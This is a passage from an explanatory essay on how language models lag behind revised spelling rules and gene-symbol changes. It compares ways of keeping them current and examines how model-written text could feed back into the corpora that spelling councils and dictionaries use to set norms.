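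In this case the committee changed the symbols to suit its users' habits, and the specialists who had liked the old ones then had to accept the change. Its new guidelines still make stability a priority, especially for genes linked to disease, because doctors and patients also rely on the names. By August 2020 it had marked 1,773 symbols as stable, meaning that it does not intend to change them.

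### Why models lag

A model learns from text that people wrote over many years, most of it before any recent revision. Suppose 30% of the relevant training text postdates a reform, and writers use the new form 60% of the time in that text. If nobody used the form earlier, its share of the whole is:

0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

A model that matches the frequencies in its data will therefore write the new form 18% of the time, although current writers use it 60% of the time. If the developer sets the model to always pick the more probable form, it will never write the new one. Doubling the amount of text from after the reform would raise the 18% to about 28%, and the model would write the new form half the time only if 83% of the text came from after the reform.

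The model may do better when the prompt indicates how recent the text should be. A current date or recent vocabulary may lead the model to draw more on the newer part of its data, where the share is 60%. Preference training can also help, but only if raters know the new rule and notice when an answer breaks it.

The lag also depends on whether an institution was following usage or trying to change it:

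| Revision | What the older text contains | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| Council withdraws *Jogurt* (2024) | Almost always *Joghurt* | Very little |
| Council restores the compulsory comma (2024) | Compulsory before the 1996 reform, optional for years after it | Hard to predict |
| Committee replaces SEPT1 with SEPTIN1 (2019) | Mostly SEPT1 | Large |

When an institution codifies existing usage, a model trained on that usage often follows the norm before the institution adopts it. A model's comma use is less predictable because writers often depart from the official rules, as Stark (2026) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Kommasetzung*, so the training text is inconsistent even within one period. Renamed gene symbols are the hardest case because a committee chose the new ones and decades of papers contain the old ones.

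### Retraining, looking up and dating the rules

A model retrained on examples of the new form can use it fluently in any sentence without an outside source. But the developer has to retrain the model after each revision. The 2024 changes alone required the Duden's editors to alter several hundred places in their dictionary. The model also keeps what it learned from older text, so the old form may return in unusual contexts.

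The alternative is to have the model, or a program that checks its answers, consult the official source. This works well for gene symbols because the HGNC's records link old symbols to new ones, and since June 2020 it has archived its complete dataset every month. A developer can compare two monthly files to find every change, and a laboratory can note which version it used. Because the list is outside the model, updating it once corrects every later answer.

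Looking up a rule helps only if the model detects that a word may have changed or the developer checks every answer. Some rules also need judgement. A program can replace SEPT1 with SEPTIN1 in a table of genes, but to check an accent on *solo* it would have to decide whether the writer could reasonably see an ambiguity. The lookup also has to use the rule itself, since news reports about the accent contradicted one another.

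A list of current forms also can't answer questions about the past. Someone who wants to know whether a teacher marked an old essay fairly needs the rules that applied on that day. The developer can provide them by storing each rule with a start date, an end date and the place where it applies. Under the 2006 compromise, for instance, schools stopped tolerating outdated spellings on different dates:

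| Place | Last day of tolerance |
|---|---|
| Germany and German-speaking Belgium | 31 July 2007 |
| Austria and South Tyrol | 31 July 2008 |
| Switzerland and Liechtenstein | 31 July 2009 |

An outdated spelling in an essay from October 2008 was a mistake in Vienna but not in Zurich. Under rules that include dates, a model should also leave the old spelling unchanged in a quotation from 1990, and search for both SEPT1 and SEPTIN1 when a user wants every paper on the gene.

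End dates can change too. In July 2004, Heller (2004) announced in *Rechtschreibreform* that old spellings would count as mistakes in school from 1 August 2005. The compromise replaced that timetable, so a program that had stored the original date and never rechecked it would have marked some pupils wrongly. A dated rule should therefore also include the date when somebody last confirmed it.

For most purposes, a developer should probably combine these methods by training the model to consult a dated list and fit its terms into a sentence. Liao and Melero's translation models learned this kind of skill, since they followed glossaries even in a language their terminology data did not cover. Retraining on individual forms makes the most sense for changes that affect nearly every page, such as the comma rule, where looking up each case would be slow.

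### How six models spell foreign words

Researchers at the Leibniz Institute for the German Language, where the council has its office, measured how models handle spellings that the council was watching. *Orthographic diversity in Large Language Models* (Lang, Gierke and Tu, 2025) covers 48 foreign words, some spelled with either *f* or *ph*, like *Kalligrafie* and *Kalligraphie* (calligraphy), and others with either *ee* or *é*, like *Dekolletee* and *Dekolleté* (a low neckline). An earlier study of text collections for the council had counted how often writers use each spelling.

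For each word, the researchers wrote a context sentence and a second sentence containing the word in one of its two spellings. They calculated the surprisal of each spelling, which is its negative log-probability, so a less expected spelling scores higher. The gap is the difference in surprisal between the two spellings. With natural logarithms, a gap of 2 means the model assigns one spelling about 7.4 times (e²) the probability of the other.

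The six models tested included DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and three versions of Llama. For *ee* and *é*, the models mostly gave the higher probability to the spelling that writers prefer, and the gap between the two probabilities tended to be larger where writers were more united. For *f* and *ph*, the models often gave *ph* the higher probability, even though writers in the text collections used *f* more often for all but two of the words.

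Lag could explain this, because *ph* was the usual spelling of many such words before the reform. Other languages in the training text could also explain it, since English and French have *ph* in the same places. The study did not separate these possible causes. The *ph* spelling is also not always wrong. The council treats *Biographie* as equal to *Biografie*, while Pabst's guide keeps *ph* for technical language and tells Austrian schools to use *f* in everyday writing. Under that guide, a model that writes *Delphin* ("dolphin") would be right in a biology textbook but not in a children's story.

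So far, Lang and colleagues have only pilot results on what models write. They asked two versions of Llama to fill in a blank in a sentence for each of four words, 100 times per sentence, and to write short articles likely to contain the words. The results did not match the differences in probability between spellings. The two spellings of *Kalligrafie* had been almost equally probable, so sampling from those probabilities should have produced both many times, but only one appeared. The spellings of *Frappé* (an iced drink) had differed greatly in probability, yet the output varied.

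The gap-filling instructions were in English, which may have encouraged foreign spellings. The models also often produced forms that are wrong under any rule, such as *Decolleté*. These results are a reason to test a model's spelling by having it write, as well as by measuring probabilities. Such a test can quickly become outdated. The council withdrew *Dekolletee* and *Frappee* in 2024, so two of the pilot's four words no longer have two official spellings.

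### When model output becomes evidence

Lang and colleagues also describe how a model's spelling could reach the official rules. Individual writers accept spellings that a chatbot suggests. Journalists use chatbots too, and readers treat the press as a guide to what is correct. The council then counts spellings in collections that include press texts. Part of this route already exists. Kunkel-Razum reports that *Bild* has abolished its proofreading department and leaves corrections to AI. She adds that the Duden's editors choose most new words from their own text collection, so chatbots could influence vocabulary in the same way.

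A simple formula gives an idea of the possible effect. If people use a spelling with frequency h, models use it with frequency x, and models write a share m of the text, the council will observe:

observed frequency = (1 − m) × h + m × x

Suppose people write *f* 70% of the time and models 40%. If models wrote half the text, the council would see *f* in 55% of cases, and people's clear preference would look like a nearly even split. A rare spelling's share could change even more in relative terms. If people used a disappearing spelling 0.5% of the time and models 10%, it would appear in 2.4% of cases once models wrote a fifth of the text. The council might then keep a spelling that people almost never use.

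Many researchers expect models to make writing more uniform. Lang and colleagues cite work which found that machine-written English varies less in style than human writing, but they suggest that spelling might become more varied because some models often produce rare variants. The evidence for this is limited to a pilot with two models, one of which mostly kept to the more probable spelling. The effect of models on variation probably differs from word to word.

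A feedback loop causes drift only if something pushes usage the same way in every round. Suppose people always use *f* 70% of the time, and each new model copies a collection written half by people and half by the previous model. If the first model used *f* 40% of the time, the next three would use it 55%, 62.5% and 66% of the time, moving back towards human usage. If preference training also halved the odds of *f* in each round, the models would settle at about 36% and the collection at about 53%, even though people had not changed their habits.

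People may change their habits too. *gemini paper* (esteeschwarz, 2026), a student draft, cites evidence from Yakura and colleagues (2025) that ChatGPT has influenced spoken language. The draft tries to reproduce their method, which compares how often people used words typical of ChatGPT before and after its release, and reports a similar result. A rise after the release is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it, because words also become fashionable for other reasons. Some speakers may also be reading from a script that a chatbot wrote, rather than using words they picked up from one.

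The Spanish academy's search for new words faces the same problem. Its observatory draws on the press, social networks and blogs, as Lorenci describes, and chatbots can write for all of these. A word that one popular model overuses could look like a new habit among thousands of Spanish speakers. Detection alone does not put a word in the dictionary, but linguists who check the word will probably look for examples in the same kinds of text. The French terminology commission is less exposed to this problem because existing usage is not among its criteria.

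### Freezing a norm or letting it drift

If assistants enforced the official rules everywhere, the rules might stop changing. Several of the German changes of 2024 began as departures from the standard, or as spellings it did not cover. The council permitted both *gelikt* and *geliked* for "liked", and the capitalised *Guten Tag sagen* (to say hello), after seeing writers use them. An AI proofreader that had corrected these spellings before publication would have removed the evidence of their use. A lagging model would have a similar effect, because it would keep adding the old form to the text collections after people had begun to abandon it.

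Some norms should stay fixed, such as the symbols for disease genes. The HGNC wants these to be stable, and patients gain nothing when one changes. Everyday spelling should be able to change, because the German spelling council's authority rests largely on its claim to follow what people write.

Drift causes a different problem if a council codifies a habit that came from a model and developers then train the next model on the official rule. The habit gains an authority that nobody meant to give it. The public would believe that the council had recorded their usage, when it had partly recorded a developer's training data or the tastes of the developer's raters.

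Drift is probably the more serious danger, because it is harder to undo. An institution that notices a frozen rule can change it, and models that use the official list will then apply the new version. But once human and machine text are mixed in a collection without labels, nobody can reliably separate them. Norm-setting bodies should therefore protect their evidence now, even though much of the text they hold is older than chatbots.

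The easiest safeguard is to date every text and keep the collections from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, as a baseline. If a spelling became more common only after that, the council would know to investigate. But a baseline can't show how people write today, and a council that relied on it alone would also keep the norm from changing.

Codifiers also need new text that they know people wrote, such as handwritten exam papers or writing from volunteers who work without AI assistants. The Spanish academy's tool for collecting regional usage directly from speakers could provide some of this. Krome and Roll compared professional with non-professional writers over the 20 years after the German spelling reform. Such comparisons could help show whether a new spelling comes from editors and their software, though private writers use chatbots too.

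Developers could help by publishing how often their models use each variant. If the council also knew what share of a collection models had written, it could rearrange the formula to estimate human usage:

h = (observed frequency − m × x) / (1 − m)

With the earlier figures, this gives (0.55 − 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.5, or 70%. The share m is hard to measure because publishers would have to record which articles a model wrote or corrected. A small error in m also changes the result more as m grows. Estimating m at 60% instead of 50% would raise the estimate of human usage to 77.5%.
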